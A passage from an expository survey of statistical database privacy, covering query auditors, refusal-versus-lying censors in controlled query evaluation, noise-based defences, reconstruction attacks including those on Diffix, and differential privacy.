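*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies this rule to an adversary's beliefs. It starts with a policy that rejects a query if the answer would lead the adversary to assign a probability above 15% to the true secret. Suppose the adversary thinks that a person is equally likely to be any age from 21 to 30, and asks whether they are over 28. A "no" would leave eight ages at 12.5% each, which the policy allows, but a "yes" would leave two ages at 50% each. A system that checked only the true age would reject the query only for people aged 29 or 30, so a rejection would reveal that the answer is "yes".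 The system therefore has to check every possible age, and in this case reject the query whatever the person's age.

The linear-algebra test for sums is already simulatable. It uses only the list of people in each query, not their salaries, so the adversary could have predicted that the auditor would refuse the total for Adams and Cook. With maxima, the auditor has to consider every possible answer to the new query. Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that a simulatable auditor can do this when the policy forbids only exact disclosure. The auditor doesn't have to try every number, because only the possible answer's rank among the earlier answers matters. With *t* earlier answers, there are at most 2*t* + 1 cases, one for each earlier answer and one for each gap between, above or below them.

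In the example with four values, this auditor refuses to give the largest of the first three wherever the 10 is. It can still give the largest of the third to sixth values, because whatever the answer is, each reported maximum could belong to at least two people.

### Harmless answers that the auditor must withhold

Once the adversary knows that the three numbers add up to 15, a simulatable auditor must always refuse to disclose the largest, because an answer of 5 would show that all three are 5. If the numbers are whole and not negative, there are 136 ways to assign them to the three people. The auditor refuses in all 136 cases, although the answer would disclose someone's exact number only when all three are 5. The same problem arises if the requests come in the opposite order. If the adversary first learns that the largest number is 9, the auditor must refuse to disclose the sum, because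 an answer of 27 would show that all three are 9.

An auditor could answer most of the harmless cases and refuse the rest at random to hide the dangerous one, but repeated refusals can still make an adversary fairly sure of it. Suppose the auditor always refuses when the largest number is 5 and otherwise refuses one time in ten. An adversary who considers all 136 assignments equally likely starts with a 0.7% belief that all three numbers are 5. One refusal raises this to 7%. If the auditor makes a fresh random choice each time, a second refusal raises it to 43% and a third to 88%.

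The auditor could remember its choice and give the same response to a repeated query, but the adversary might then vary the query, for instance by adding a fourth person whose number it knows to be low. Even a single refusal would still be ten times as probable in the dangerous case as in any other. If the auditor refused at random more often, each refusal would reveal less, but refusals would reveal nothing only if the auditor refused every time, which would make it simulatable again.

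Choosing the additional refusals deliberately works better. The auditor could refuse whenever the largest number is 5 or 6. Ten of the 136 assignments meet this condition, so a refusal would not disclose anyone's exact number, and the auditor could answer in the other 126 cases. The refusal would still reveal that all three numbers lie between 3 and 6, and the auditor would have to allow for this when checking later queries.

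Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, propose an auditor that works out everything each refusal reveals and checks every new query against both this information and the earlier answers. The method covers sums, maxima, minima and deviations, in any mixture. It requires solving a series of convex optimisation problems, which can be done efficiently but takes more computation than updating a table of ones and zeros.

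### Limiting the change in belief

A policy that forbids only exact disclosure would allow an adversary to learn that Dodd earns between $14,900 and $15,100. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore introduced another definition, probabilistic compromise, which divides the range of possible values into small intervals. For each person and each interval, the auditor compares the probabilities, before and after the answers, that the person's value lies in that interval. If the ratio of the two is too far from 1, the answers have compromised that person's privacy.

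Suppose salaries are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $100,000, the intervals are $10,000 wide, and the policy allows the ratio of each interval's probability after an answer to its probability before to range from 0.8 to 1.25. Each person starts with a 10% chance of being in any given interval. If the system reports that two people earn $50,000 in total, neither can earn more than that. Each person's chance of being in any of the five upper intervals falls to zero, and their chance of being in each of the five lower ones doubles to 20%, so the answer breaches the policy without disclosing an exact salary. A total for 100 people has much less effect. Even if it is one standard deviation above what the adversary expected, each person's chance of being in the top interval rises only to about 11.6%, and their chance of being in the bottom one falls to about 8.4%.

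Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that a simulatable auditor can enforce this standard for sums. The auditor may not use the true answer, so it generates many random data sets that fit the earlier answers and calculates the new query's answer on each. If too many of these answers would breach the policy, it refuses the query. Over a fixed number of queries, the probability that the adversary ever achieves a breach stays below a limit that the administrator chooses.

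The newer definition has the advantage of letting the auditor disregard a danger that is improbable enough, whereas the ban on exact disclosure forces a refusal over a single dangerous data set among any number of harmless ones, as in the case of the three fives. But the auditor needs the probability distribution from which the data came. If salaries cluster around a few pay grades and the auditor's calculation treats them as evenly spread, it may badly misestimate how much an adversary would learn. Generating random data sets that fit a long list of answers also takes a lot of computation.

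The newer definition is also hard to satisfy for maxima. If the highest salary in a group is $70,000, nobody's salary in the group can be in the top three intervals. An auditor can therefore give a maximum only when it is almost certain to fall in the top interval, as in a very large group, and such an answer is of little use.

### How long the answers last

How much this inconveniences honest users depends on how many of their queries the auditor refuses. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) reports that an auditor for sums can work with few refusals on a large database.

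In a database of *n* people, *n* independent totals are enough to solve for every value, so the auditor can give at most *n* − 1 totals that can't be calculated from earlier ones. With 1,000 people, the limit is 999, no matter how many users the auditor serves or how long it runs. After that, it must refuse every query whose answer can't be calculated from those already given.

Users can reach the limit much sooner if the early queries are badly chosen. With Adams, Baker and Cook, the auditor can give two of the three pair totals. But if somebody first asks for the total of all three, the auditor must refuse every pair, because subtracting a pair's total from the full total would reveal the third person's salary. The order of the queries therefore affects what later users can learn, and a careless or hostile user can make the database less useful for everyone else.

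### Colluding users, outside knowledge and changing data

An auditor that keeps a separate log for each user cannot detect collusion. If two users each sent one of the two queries that expose Dodd's salary, neither log would contain anything suspicious. One person with two accounts could do the same.

A single log for all users prevents them from combining their answers to work out a protected value, but they must then share one allowance of answers, even if none of them would ever collude. Users also cannot predict every refusal, because some result from queries they have not seen. Such a refusal may hint at what other people have asked, but it cannot disclose a protected value. The auditor bases it entirely on the shared log, and even someone who had read every answer in that log could not work out a protected value from them.

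A shared log does not record what users know from other sources. The total for Adams and Baker passes the unit-vector test, but Baker can subtract his own salary to find Adams's. The auditor can treat Baker's salary as an answer he has already received, but in general this requires guessing who knows what. Protecting 1,000 people against any three of them pooling their salaries would take about 166 million runs of the test if each trio were checked separately. Outside knowledge lets users infer more from the answers, but it does not make a simulatable auditor's refusals any more informative, since the auditor would have refused whatever the undisclosed data were.

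The proof that refusals reveal nothing also assumes that the adversary knows which people each query covers. Real users describe groups by their characteristics and may not know who belongs to them. Suppose the system has given the women's total salary and then refuses the total for women who are not computer science professors. If those are the only two queries so far, the refusal reveals that exactly one woman is a computer science professor. The disclosure could matter more if the query excluded women with a particular diagnosis instead of a job title.

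Changes to the data cause similar problems. Suppose the system reports the total salary of the statistics department, a newcomer joins the department, and someone repeats the query. An auditor that compared only the wording would allow the repeat, and the difference between the two answers would be the newcomer's salary. The auditor therefore has to log which records each query covered. It would then detect that the difference between two rows is the newcomer's unit vector, and refuse the query. But if the system refuses a query it answered earlier, the adversary can infer that one person has joined or left.

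If Baker gets a pay rise between two identical queries, the difference between the totals is the amount of the rise. An auditor that treats his old and new salaries as separate values will find no unit vector, because the answers reveal neither salary. The administrator has to decide whether to protect the rise too.

In *Auditing Compliance with a Hippocratic Database*, Agrawal, Bayardo and colleagues describe a framework for investigations after the fact. It logs the text of every query and records updates to the data. An investigator specifies the sensitive data, and the system lists the queries that accessed them. They report that the logging slows queries very little. However, the users already have their answers by the time the investigator sees the list.

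## Is it safer to refuse or to lie?

An adversary can also combine answers without subtracting one from another. In a bank example from Biskup et al., a user asks for a client's account number and then for the balance of the account with that number. Neither answer alone links the client to the balance, but the two together do because account numbers are unique within the bank.

Logical databases hold facts and rules, and they answer a yes-or-no query by working out what follows from them. Controlled query evaluation protects such databases with a censor, a program that checks each true answer before the user sees it. The censor keeps a log of the user's assumed initial knowledge and every answer given since. If the true answer and the log together would imply something the policy protects, the censor either refuses to answer or returns the opposite answer, which the literature calls lying.

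Biskup and Weibert's *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* traces the method to Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, who proposed refusals in 1983, and to Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian, who proposed lies in 1995. A refusal can itself reveal the answer. If a recruiter asks whether job applicants have cancer, and the censor refuses only for those who do, each refusal reveals that the applicant has cancer.

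### What the policy protects

Biskup and Weibert distinguish two kinds of protected statement. A potential secret is a statement that the user must not learn if it is true. For example, a recruiter may learn that an applicant doesn't have cancer, but not that an applicant does. The administrator writes the policy without looking at the data, so it covers applicants with and without cancer. A secrecy protects both a statement and its negation. If an employer wants to prevent sex discrimination, the recruiter must not learn whether an applicant is male.

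It also matters whether the user knows the policy. A recruiter who didn't know it couldn't be sure what a refusal about cancer meant, since the policy might protect the statement that the applicant does *not* have cancer. A censor can therefore refuse less often when the policy is unknown. But most recruiters could guess what a medical database keeps confidential, and few would seriously think it was hiding the absence of cancer. *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) makes the safer assumption that the attacker knows the policy, the rules and the censor's algorithm, and lacks only the data. Cryptographers make a similar assumption about codes.

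### Refusing whatever the truth is

Biskup and Weibert, in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, describe a censor that considers both possible answers to a query and refuses if either one, added to the log, would imply a potential secret. This decision doesn't depend on the true answer, so a refusal doesn't reveal it. The refusals are therefore simulatable, like those of the auditors in the previous section.

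Suppose an applicant has cancer but neither AIDS nor influenza. Cancer and AIDS are potential secrets, and the recruiter knows that anyone whom the database lists as ill has at least one of the three diseases. In this example, adapted from Biskup and Weibert, the recruiter asks four questions:

1. Is the applicant ill? Neither answer would prove that the applicant has cancer or that the applicant has AIDS, so the censor lets the true answer, "yes", through.
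2. Does the applicant have influenza? Again neither answer would prove either secret, and the censor answers "no".
3. Does the applicant have AIDS? "Yes" would state one secret, and "no" would leave cancer as the only possible illness. The censor refuses.
4. Does the applicant have cancer? The censor refuses for the same reason.

The recruiter can't tell which of the two diseases the applicant has, so the censor has enforced the policy. But the recruiter knows it is one of them, which may be enough reason to reject the applicant. To prevent this, the administrator would have to list "cancer or AIDS" as a third potential secret, and the censor would then refuse the question about influenza too.

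This protection also disadvantages healthy applicants. If the recruiter first asks whether an applicant has cancer, the censor refuses to answer even when the answer is a harmless "no".

### Lying about two secrets

A censor that lies has to keep its answers consistent. Suppose another applicant has both cancer and AIDS, the policy protects both facts, and the censor lies only when the true answer would prove one of them. The recruiter asks whether the applicant has cancer or AIDS. The censor truthfully says "yes", because that doesn't prove either disease separately. The recruiter then asks about cancer, and the censor falsely says "no". From these two answers the recruiter can correctly infer that the applicant has AIDS.

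The next question is about AIDS, and the censor again says "no". The three answers now contradict each other, so a recruiter who knows the system would realise that the censor is lying to protect a secret.

Biskup, Seiler and Weibert, in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*, therefore have the censor protect the disjunction of all the potential secrets, the statement that at least one of them is true. The censor lies exactly when

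log + true answer ⊨ secret 1 or secret 2 or … or secret *m*

where ⊨ means "logically implies". In the example, it now answers "no" to the question about cancer or AIDS, and "no" again to the questions about each disease.

Such a censor always has a safe answer. If "yes" and "no" would each imply the disjunction when added to the log, the log must already have implied it, because one of the two answers has to be true. The censor never lets the log imply the disjunction, so whenever the truth is harmful, the opposite answer is safe. There is always a possible database in which all the answers are true and the applicant has neither disease. A censor protecting that database would have given the same answers without lying, so the recruiter can't tell which database is real.

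The guarantee fails if the recruiter knows from the start that the applicant has at least one of the two diseases. Refusal can still protect the applicant in that case, because the recruiter doesn't yet know which disease it is.

### Lies about things that nobody wants to hide

Protecting the disjunction can force the censor to lie about harmless facts. In the earlier example, the applicant has only cancer. If a user asks whether the applicant has cancer or AIDS, the censor says "no". If the user then asks whether the applicant is ill, the censor says "yes". These answers leave influenza as the only possible illness, so if the user next asks about influenza, the censor has to say "yes", although the applicant does not have it and influenza was never a secret.

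In a hospital, a false answer could lead a doctor to treat the wrong disease. Biskup and Weibert say the main advantage of refusal is that the answers the system does give are reliable. They say its main disadvantage is that the user notices at once that the system is withholding something.

Users can also detect lies. Suppose the censor keeps a separate log for each user, and a colleague first asks whether the same applicant has influenza. The censor does not need to lie to the colleague, so it answers "no". If the two users compare notes and know how the censor works, they can conclude that the colleague's answer is true and that the applicant has cancer or AIDS. The first user could reach the same conclusion alone after learning from another source that the applicant does not have influenza.

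### Which method gives more useful answers?

*For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) compares the two methods when the policy hides whether a statement is true or false and the user doesn't know which statements are protected. It finds that refusal can give more useful answers than lying while protecting the same secrets. The influenza example suggests that this is partly because a false answer, unlike a refusal, restricts what the censor can say later.

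Lying of this kind doesn't work at all if the user knows which secrecies the policy contains. The disjunction "male or not male" is always true, so the log implies it before the first query. Either true answer would be harmful, so the censor would negate it, and a recruiter who knew this rule could learn the truth by reversing the reply.

For potential secrets that the user knows about, neither method is always better. Biskup and Bonatti (2002), in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, include a combination of the two in their comparison. A combined censor tells the truth if that is safe, lies if only the truth is harmful, and refuses if both answers are harmful. Because it can refuse, it doesn't have to protect the disjunction. The table shows how each censor would respond to a recruiter's opening question when cancer and AIDS are potential secrets:

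| Applicant | Question | Refusal | Lying | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Cancer? | Refuses | "No" (true) | "No" (true) |
| Has cancer | Cancer? | Refuses | "No" (false) | "No" (false) |
| Has cancer | Cancer or AIDS? | "Yes" (true) | "No" (false) | "Yes" (true) |

The combined censor gives a true answer in two of the three cases, while each of the other censors does so in only one. It doesn't hide that the applicant has one of the two diseases, but the policy doesn't require it to.

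The combination is best here if the comparison counts true answers. But a recruiter who knows how the system works can't tell the two "no" answers about cancer apart. The lying censor would say "no" about every applicant, so its answer is as uninformative as a refusal given to everyone. A recruiter who doesn't know about the lies learns something true about healthy applicants and something false about ill ones. It is doubtful whether such answers are more useful than a refusal, and that probably depends on what the user does with them.

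Studer and Werner (2014) prove in *Censors for Boolean Description Logic* that a censor cannot be both minimally invasive and repudiating if it never lies, never contradicts itself and decides each answer without knowing the later queries. A minimally invasive censor distorts an answer only when the truth would leak a secret. A repudiating censor gives answers that always fit some alternative database in which none of the secrets is true, even if the adversary knows the censor's algorithm. A censor that refuses only for ill applicants is minimally invasive, and one that refuses for everybody is repudiating. *No-Go Theorems for Data Privacy* (2020) proves two similar results in a more abstract setting.

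A lying censor can have all these properties except truthfulness, and Studer and Werner conclude that lies need not be combined with refusals. Their conclusion depends on using a database that may contain complex statements as well as plain facts, and on letting the censor falsely answer "unknown". Almost nothing follows from "unknown" in such a database, so the censor can nearly always tell a harmless lie.

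### "I don't know" and "neither confirm nor deny"

Answering "unknown" is less safe in a database that holds only plain facts and no rules. Suppose such a database confirms that *if* an applicant attends a certain clinic, the applicant has cancer, but answers "unknown" when asked whether the applicant attends the clinic. It could confirm the first statement only if it listed the applicant as not attending or as having cancer. If it listed the applicant as not attending, it would have answered "no" instead of "unknown", so the applicant has cancer.

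For databases with missing entries, Biskup and Weibert (2005), in *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, describe a censor that uses only refusals. Asked about cancer, it answers "no" if the applicant is healthy, and it refuses if the applicant has cancer or if the entry is blank. A refusal therefore never proves that an applicant is ill. But suppose 1% of applicants have cancer and 4% have a blank entry. By Bayes' rule, if blank entries are no more common among ill applicants, a refusal raises the probability of cancer from 1% to

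0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 20%

The censor meets its standard, since the applicant may still be healthy, but a recruiter might well reject an applicant over a one-in-five chance of cancer. To keep the probability at 1%, the censor would have to refuse to answer for healthy applicants as well.

Sometimes even the existence of a record is sensitive. Biskup and Weibert give the example of Jim, who secretly goes to a football match when he is supposed to be doing housework. His wife must not learn whether his team won, or even that he knows the result, because that would reveal where he was.

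Public authorities have the same problem with requests for information. According to guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (*Determining whether we hold environmental information*), an authority asked for environmental information must usually tell the requester whether it holds any, even if it withholds the content. It may "neither confirm nor deny" that it holds such information only when confirming or denying would itself harm national security or breach data protection principles.

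Refusing to confirm or deny something protects a secret only if the authority also refuses when it has nothing to hide. Suppose a journalist asks a police force whether it is investigating a certain politician. If the force says "no" whenever there is no investigation and refuses to confirm or deny only when there is one, the journalist can infer from a refusal that the politician is under investigation.

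The force doesn't have to treat all requests this way, but it has to define the class of requests beforehand, for instance as all questions about whether a named person is under investigation, and apply the rule consistently. The Isle of Man Government's *Neither confirm nor deny* (2017) warns that if an authority first says it does not hold some information and later neither confirms nor denies holding it, the requester may conclude that it has since obtained the information. A uniform reply also prevents the force from clearing a politician who is the subject of a false rumour.

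### Policies over ontologies

Much of the recent research concerns ontologies, which are formal vocabularies with rules that connect their terms. A hospital's ontology might state that everyone admitted to a ward is a patient. Both the system and an adversary can use such rules to deduce facts that nobody entered.

Traditional policies for ontologies consist of denials, rules that each name a combination of facts users must not learn. Denials can hide more than intended. In an example from AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies*, a denial meant to hide who has been admitted to a hospital also prevents the system from revealing that the hospital has any patients. The article summarises *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024), which proposes rules about what the user may know. One such rule lets a user learn that someone is a patient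 only if the user can also learn that that person has consented to the disclosure.

A system can often satisfy a policy in several ways. Suppose users may learn that Ann is in hospital or that she is in a drug trial, but not both. An optimal censor, one that hides no more than it must, could hide either fact. *Controlled Query Evaluation for Datalog and OWL 2 Profile Ontologies* (2015) studies when optimal censors exist and how to compute them, but a system still needs a way to choose between optimal censors.

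One approach is to give only the answers that every optimal censor would allow. The system would then disclose neither fact about Ann. But if a user asked whether she is in hospital *or* in the trial, it would say "yes", because each censor reveals one of the two. If only one of the facts were true, the system would not have needed to hide it, so the user can infer that both are true. The lying censor had the same difficulty with "or". According to AIhub, this approach makes a database with secrets indistinguishable from one without them if queries combine conditions only with "and", but not if they can also use "or". The researchers' alternative is to answer only from statements that all the optimal censors have in common. The system would then disclose nothing about Ann, even in reply to the "or" question.

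Bonatti and colleagues (2025) instead let the user's questions determine what to hide. Their system answers truthfully for as long as it can, a property they call the "longest honeymoon". If the user first asks whether Ann is in hospital, the system says "yes", and from then on it answers as if the trial were not on record. They prove that the system could not have added another true answer to the ones it gave. A different choice might still have allowed more true answers overall, for instance if the first true answer rules out two later ones. Bonatti and colleagues assume that people ask their most important questions first, which may not hold for someone exploring unfamiliar data. They also treat several users as one, so a colleague's earlier question could determine what a doctor can find out about Ann.

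The amount of computation these methods need also limits them. AIhub reports that answering under the newer kind of policy is coNP-complete in general, like checking counts of yes-or-no data. But if the policy's rules do not refer to each other in a circle, the system can translate the problem into an ordinary database query. Bonatti and colleagues found a similarly efficient method for yes-or-no queries with denials, but queries for a list of names are intractable in general.

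### Keeping the log accurate

All these guarantees depend on the log matching what the adversary knows. If a recruiter knows that a certain clinic treats only cancer patients and the log does not contain this rule, the censor may confirm that an applicant goes there. The administrator could add every rule that a recruiter might know, but the censor would then refuse or distort many more answers. The administrator also has to express the policy as logical statements, which is feasible for a list of diseases but much harder for "anything that might embarrass the applicant" or for the broad categories that developers want language models to withhold.

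Changes to the data can also leak secrets. Suppose each applicant's record must contain a doctor's certificate or a medical exemption, and the exemption is secret. A user asks the system to add a certificate to a record, and the system reports that it has added one. The user can infer that the record had no certificate before, so it must contain an exemption. If the rule instead forbids a record to contain both, the system must reject the request whenever there is an exemption, and the rejection reveals the exemption.

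Biskup and colleagues extend their lying censor to updates. It may falsely report that a record already contains the requested change, or that an update succeeded when the data are unchanged. This protects the exemption, but a clerk who submits a genuine certificate may never find out that it was not recorded.

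## How much must answers be blurred to stop subtraction?

A system can also answer every query but make each answer slightly wrong. If the insurer adds random noise to its two lupus counts, an employer who subtracts one from the other gets the newcomer's true contribution, 0 or 1, mixed with the noise from both answers. How much noise the insurer needs depends on how many queries the employer may send and how freely it can choose them.

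### Averaging the noise away

If the noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, about two-thirds of the reported counts lie within 3 of the truth. When one noisy count is subtracted from another, their variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. An employer who thinks the newcomer is as likely to be ill as healthy, and guesses "ill" whenever the reported difference is above one half, will be right about 55% of the time.

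If the insurer draws fresh noise for every answer, the employer can guess much more accurately by sending the same pair of queries repeatedly and averaging the differences. The standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of repetitions, so 288 repetitions reduce it from 4.2 to 0.25, and the same guess is then right about 98% of the time. Adding more noise only increases the number of repetitions needed. Doubling its standard deviation to 6 would raise that number to 1,152, which a short program could easily send.

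### Giving the same query the same noise

To prevent averaging, the insurer can compute the noise from the text of the query and a secret key, so that a repeated query always gets the same answer. But the employer can change the noise by rewording the query or adding conditions that exclude nobody. For example, "joined before 11 December" and "joined on or before 10 December" cover the same people but get different noise because their texts differ. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, point out that conditions that exclude nobody are hard to detect in a rich query language, and that removing them can leak information too. If a system always ignored the condition "not aged 15", an adversary who noticed would learn that the database contains no 15-year-olds.

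The insurer could instead compute the noise from the list of patients who match the query. Every rewording would then get the same noise, but the noise would depend on the data. If the newcomer is healthy, the two lupus queries match the same patients, so the insurer gives the same answer twice. If the newcomer is ill, the lists differ and the answers almost certainly do too. The employer could learn the diagnosis without knowing either true count.

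### Recovering many secrets at once

An adversary can also cancel noise by combining answers to different queries. Dinur and Nissim analysed this in 2003, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their model. A database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The adversary knows everything except the bits. It asks how many people in various subsets are ill, and every answer is within a limit *E* of the true count.

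Take four patients, A, B, C and D, and a system whose answers are off by at most 1. It reports three ill patients among A, B and C, three among A, B and D, and one among all four. None of these answers settles anyone's diagnosis by itself. The adversary lists the 16 possible combinations and crosses out those that do not fit:

1. At least two of A, B and C are ill, which leaves 8 combinations.
2. At least two of A, B and D are ill, which leaves 6.
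3. At most two of the four are ill, which leaves 1: A and B are ill, and C and D are healthy.

The adversary recovered every bit even though all three reports were wrong by one. This was lucky, because if the system had reported the true count of 2 each time, twelve combinations would still have fitted.

With more people and more queries, the adversary no longer needs luck. Dinur and Nissim proved that an adversary who asks about every possible subset and then picks any combination that fits all the answers will be wrong about at most 4*E* people. A combination that is wrong about more than 4*E* people must either mark more than 2*E* ill people as healthy or mark more than 2*E* healthy people as ill. In the first case, one query covered exactly those ill people, because the adversary asked about every subset. The true count for that query is more than 2*E*, but the combination implies zero.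 No reported answer can be within *E* of both, so the adversary has already ruled the combination out. The second case works the same way.

For 1,000 people and errors of up to 50, the adversary gets at least 800 bits right. That is a serious breach if about half the people are ill, but if only 1% are, anyone could get 990 right by guessing that everyone is healthy. The attack is also impractical because it requires querying every subset of the 1,000 people, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets.

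### Few queries and many

Dinur and Nissim's other attack needs only about *n* queries, each covering a random subset. The adversary lets each bit take any value between 0 and 1, finds values that fit the answers, and rounds them. Finding those values takes linear programming, a standard method that is much faster than trying combinations one by one. However, this attack requires more accurate answers, with errors well below √*n*.

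The square root arises because the subsets are random. If a guess is wrong about *d* people, some of its mistakes raise the count for a subset and others lower it, so the count may change by only about √*d*. If answers can be off by up to *E*, the adversary therefore cannot rule out guesses that are wrong about fewer than roughly *E*² people. With 10,000 people and errors of 10, the adversary may get about 100 bits wrong, or 1%. With errors of 100, which is √*n*, the method guarantees nothing.

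The noise a system needs thus rises steeply with the number of queries. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 hid the newcomer from an employer who could ask only twice. Errors must reach the order of 100 to protect 10,000 people against about 10,000 random queries. An adversary who could ask about every subset could recover at least 80% of the bits even with errors of 500.

Some kinds of query need less noise. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, histograms, which count each person in only one category, need much less than √*n*.

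Preventing reconstruction does not by itself protect privacy. A system could delete a random half of the records, answer from the rest and double the counts. Nobody could then reconstruct most of the deleted bits, but the system might reveal everything about the records it kept.

*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, describes a different danger called tracing. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone who has a person's DNA can work out whether that person took part in a genetic study by comparing the DNA with the study's published averages and with averages for the general population. Participation alone can be sensitive if everyone in the study has the same disease. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by changing who could see such averages.

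### Three attacks on Diffix

Diffix is a commercial system that the start-up Aircloak developed with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. It let analysts run unlimited queries and added little noise to the answers. Aircloak reported that the French data protection authority had found Diffix's anonymity sufficient under European law.

The system combines both kinds of fixed noise. For each condition in a query, it adds one layer that depends on the condition and another that also depends on which people match the query. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) presents the first layer as a defence against averaging and the second as a defence against differencing. Each layer has a standard deviation of 1, so a query with many conditions gets more noise. This hindered reconstruction, because an adversary who selects a random subset person by person needs one condition per person, so the noise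 grows in proportion to √*n*.

Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, got round this obstacle during a bounty programme in which Aircloak offered up to $5,000 for a successful attack. They found that a single condition using arithmetic on the client number could select an almost random subset. They tried to learn which loans had a particular status in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They sent 3,500 queries about each of four ranges of client numbers, which together contained 455 loans. The noise in the answers had a standard deviation of 4, and the linear program recovered the status of all 455 loans correctly.

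The attack took place in a test environment, and the adversary had to know the client numbers beforehand. In a simulation, Cohen and Nissim also tried to recover the numbers. They identified 11 of the 12 in use, out of 100 possible numbers, with no false alarms. Further simulations with 100 records suggest that the attack needed fewer than 3,500 queries, since about 2,050 were enough for 99% accuracy at the same noise level. With 2,550 queries, accuracy fell below 95% once the standard deviation of the noise reached 7. Aircloak responded by forbidding mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals.

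Gadotti and colleagues instead exploited the layer of noise that depends on which people match a query. Their adversary knows several attributes of a victim, Bob, that together fit nobody else. The adversary sends two queries that match the same people, except that one also matches Bob if he has a certain disease. If he does not have it, most of the noise is the same in both answers and cancels when the adversary subtracts one from the other, so the difference centres on 0 with a variance of 2. If he has the disease, the difference centres on 1 with a variance of 2*k* + 2, where *k* is the number of known attributes.

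For five attributes, the difference has a standard deviation of about 3.5 if Bob is ill and 1.4 if he is healthy, so a difference far from zero in either direction suggests illness. The adversary gets several such differences to compare by varying which attribute it leaves out.

Imperial College London, where several of the researchers worked, announced that knowing four attributes could be enough for 99% accuracy. The published paper gives lower figures for five attributes, between 89.4% and 96.8% depending on the passage. All these figures depend on favourable conditions. On four more realistic data sets, accuracy was between 64% and 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the paper, Aircloak acknowledged the attack but replied that real data rarely met the conditions the attack required.

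The researchers then developed a stronger version. It adds redundant conditions to both queries, which makes the difference between the answers fluctuate if Bob is ill but hardly at all if he is healthy. It also automatically checks whether the conditions it requires hold. This version correctly inferred the secret attribute for 87% to 97% of all records in the same four data sets, one of which contained synthetic phone records. It used a median of 304 queries per person, and a variant that covered 55% of people needed at most 32.

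These results come from the researchers' own implementation of Diffix, not from Aircloak's software. In three of the data sets, the adversary also knew nearly all of the victim's other attributes, which is a lot to know about a stranger. However, six attributes were enough to infer the secret for 93% of the records in a data set of credit applications.

Aircloak ran another bounty programme in 2020. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020) reports that Dick, Joseph and Schutzman succeeded despite the new restriction on identifying columns. They applied arithmetic to the pick-up latitudes in a table of taxi rides. Diffix did not treat latitude as identifying, since many rides in the full table shared a value, but within a group of about 450 rides every value was different. The researchers inferred with over 95% accuracy whether passengers had paid by card or in cash. By treating each digit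 as a separate number, they also reconstructed about 90% of social security numbers in full. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions.

*Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version that removes most of the query language. Analysts can count the people in each category, or in each combination of categories, but they cannot filter records, use "or" or do arithmetic beyond grouping values into ranges. The reconstruction by Cohen and Nissim and the published attack on the noise cannot run on it, and neither can trackers, which need "or".

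The developers test Elm by measuring how well every attack they know of works against it, compared with guessing. If an attack's predictions are right with probability *P*, and guesses would be right with probability *B*, its score is

(*P* − *B*) / (1 − *B*)

An attack that is right 40% of the time when it names someone as having a PhD scores 39% if 1% of people have one, and zero if 40% do. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that such tests cannot account for attacks nobody has thought of.

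### Limiting the effect of one record

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, does not depend on a list of known attacks. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers. Let *x* and *x′* be two data sets that are identical except that one contains an additional record. A randomised system M satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

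P(M(*x*) is in S) ≤ *e*^ε × P(M(*x′*) is in S)

Here *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. With ε = 0, the answers would be equally probable with or without any one person's record, so they could not depend on the data. With ε = 0.1, adding a person's record can make any answer at most 1.105 times as probable.

By Bayes' rule, an adversary's odds change by the ratio of these probabilities. The definition therefore also limits the change in belief, regardless of what else the adversary knows about the person or how much computing power it has.

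The simplest way to satisfy the definition is the Laplace mechanism. For a count, the system adds noise *z* whose probability density is proportional to *e*^(−ε|*z*|), so each unit of distance from the truth divides the probability by *e*^ε. One person can change a count by at most 1, and so can change the probability of any reported number by at most that factor. In the earlier example, the insurer's noise was never more than 1, so a reported count of 419 proved that the newcomer was ill. Laplace noise has no maximum, so no reported count can prove whether a person is ill.

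With ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, and 95% of reported counts lie within 30 of the truth. An error of 30 is about 7% of a count of 417, but less than 0.1% of a count of 41,700.

Totals need more noise, in proportion to the most that one record could contribute. For the 12 university employees, if the system uses $25,000 as the maximum salary, the noise in the salary total has a standard deviation of about $354,000. The true total is $194,000, so the answer would be useless. For 100,000 employees with the same average salary, the same noise would be about 0.02% of the total.

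### How the losses add up

If a system answers two queries with independent noise, the probabilities of the answers multiply. The limits on how much each answer can change an adversary's odds also multiply, so the losses add. Two queries with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of 0.2, and together they can change the odds by a factor of at most *e*^0.2, or about 1.22.

Suppose an employer sends such a pair of queries and starts with a 50% belief that the newcomer is ill, which is odds of 1 to 1. The two answers can raise those odds to at most 1.22 to 1, a belief of 55%. A starting belief of 10% can rise to at most 12%. The limit is tighter in the lupus example because the earlier count cannot include the newcomer, so only the later answer can reveal anything about them. There, a belief of 50% can rise to at most 52.5%. The system still has to add both losses to its total, since other people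 may appear in both counts.

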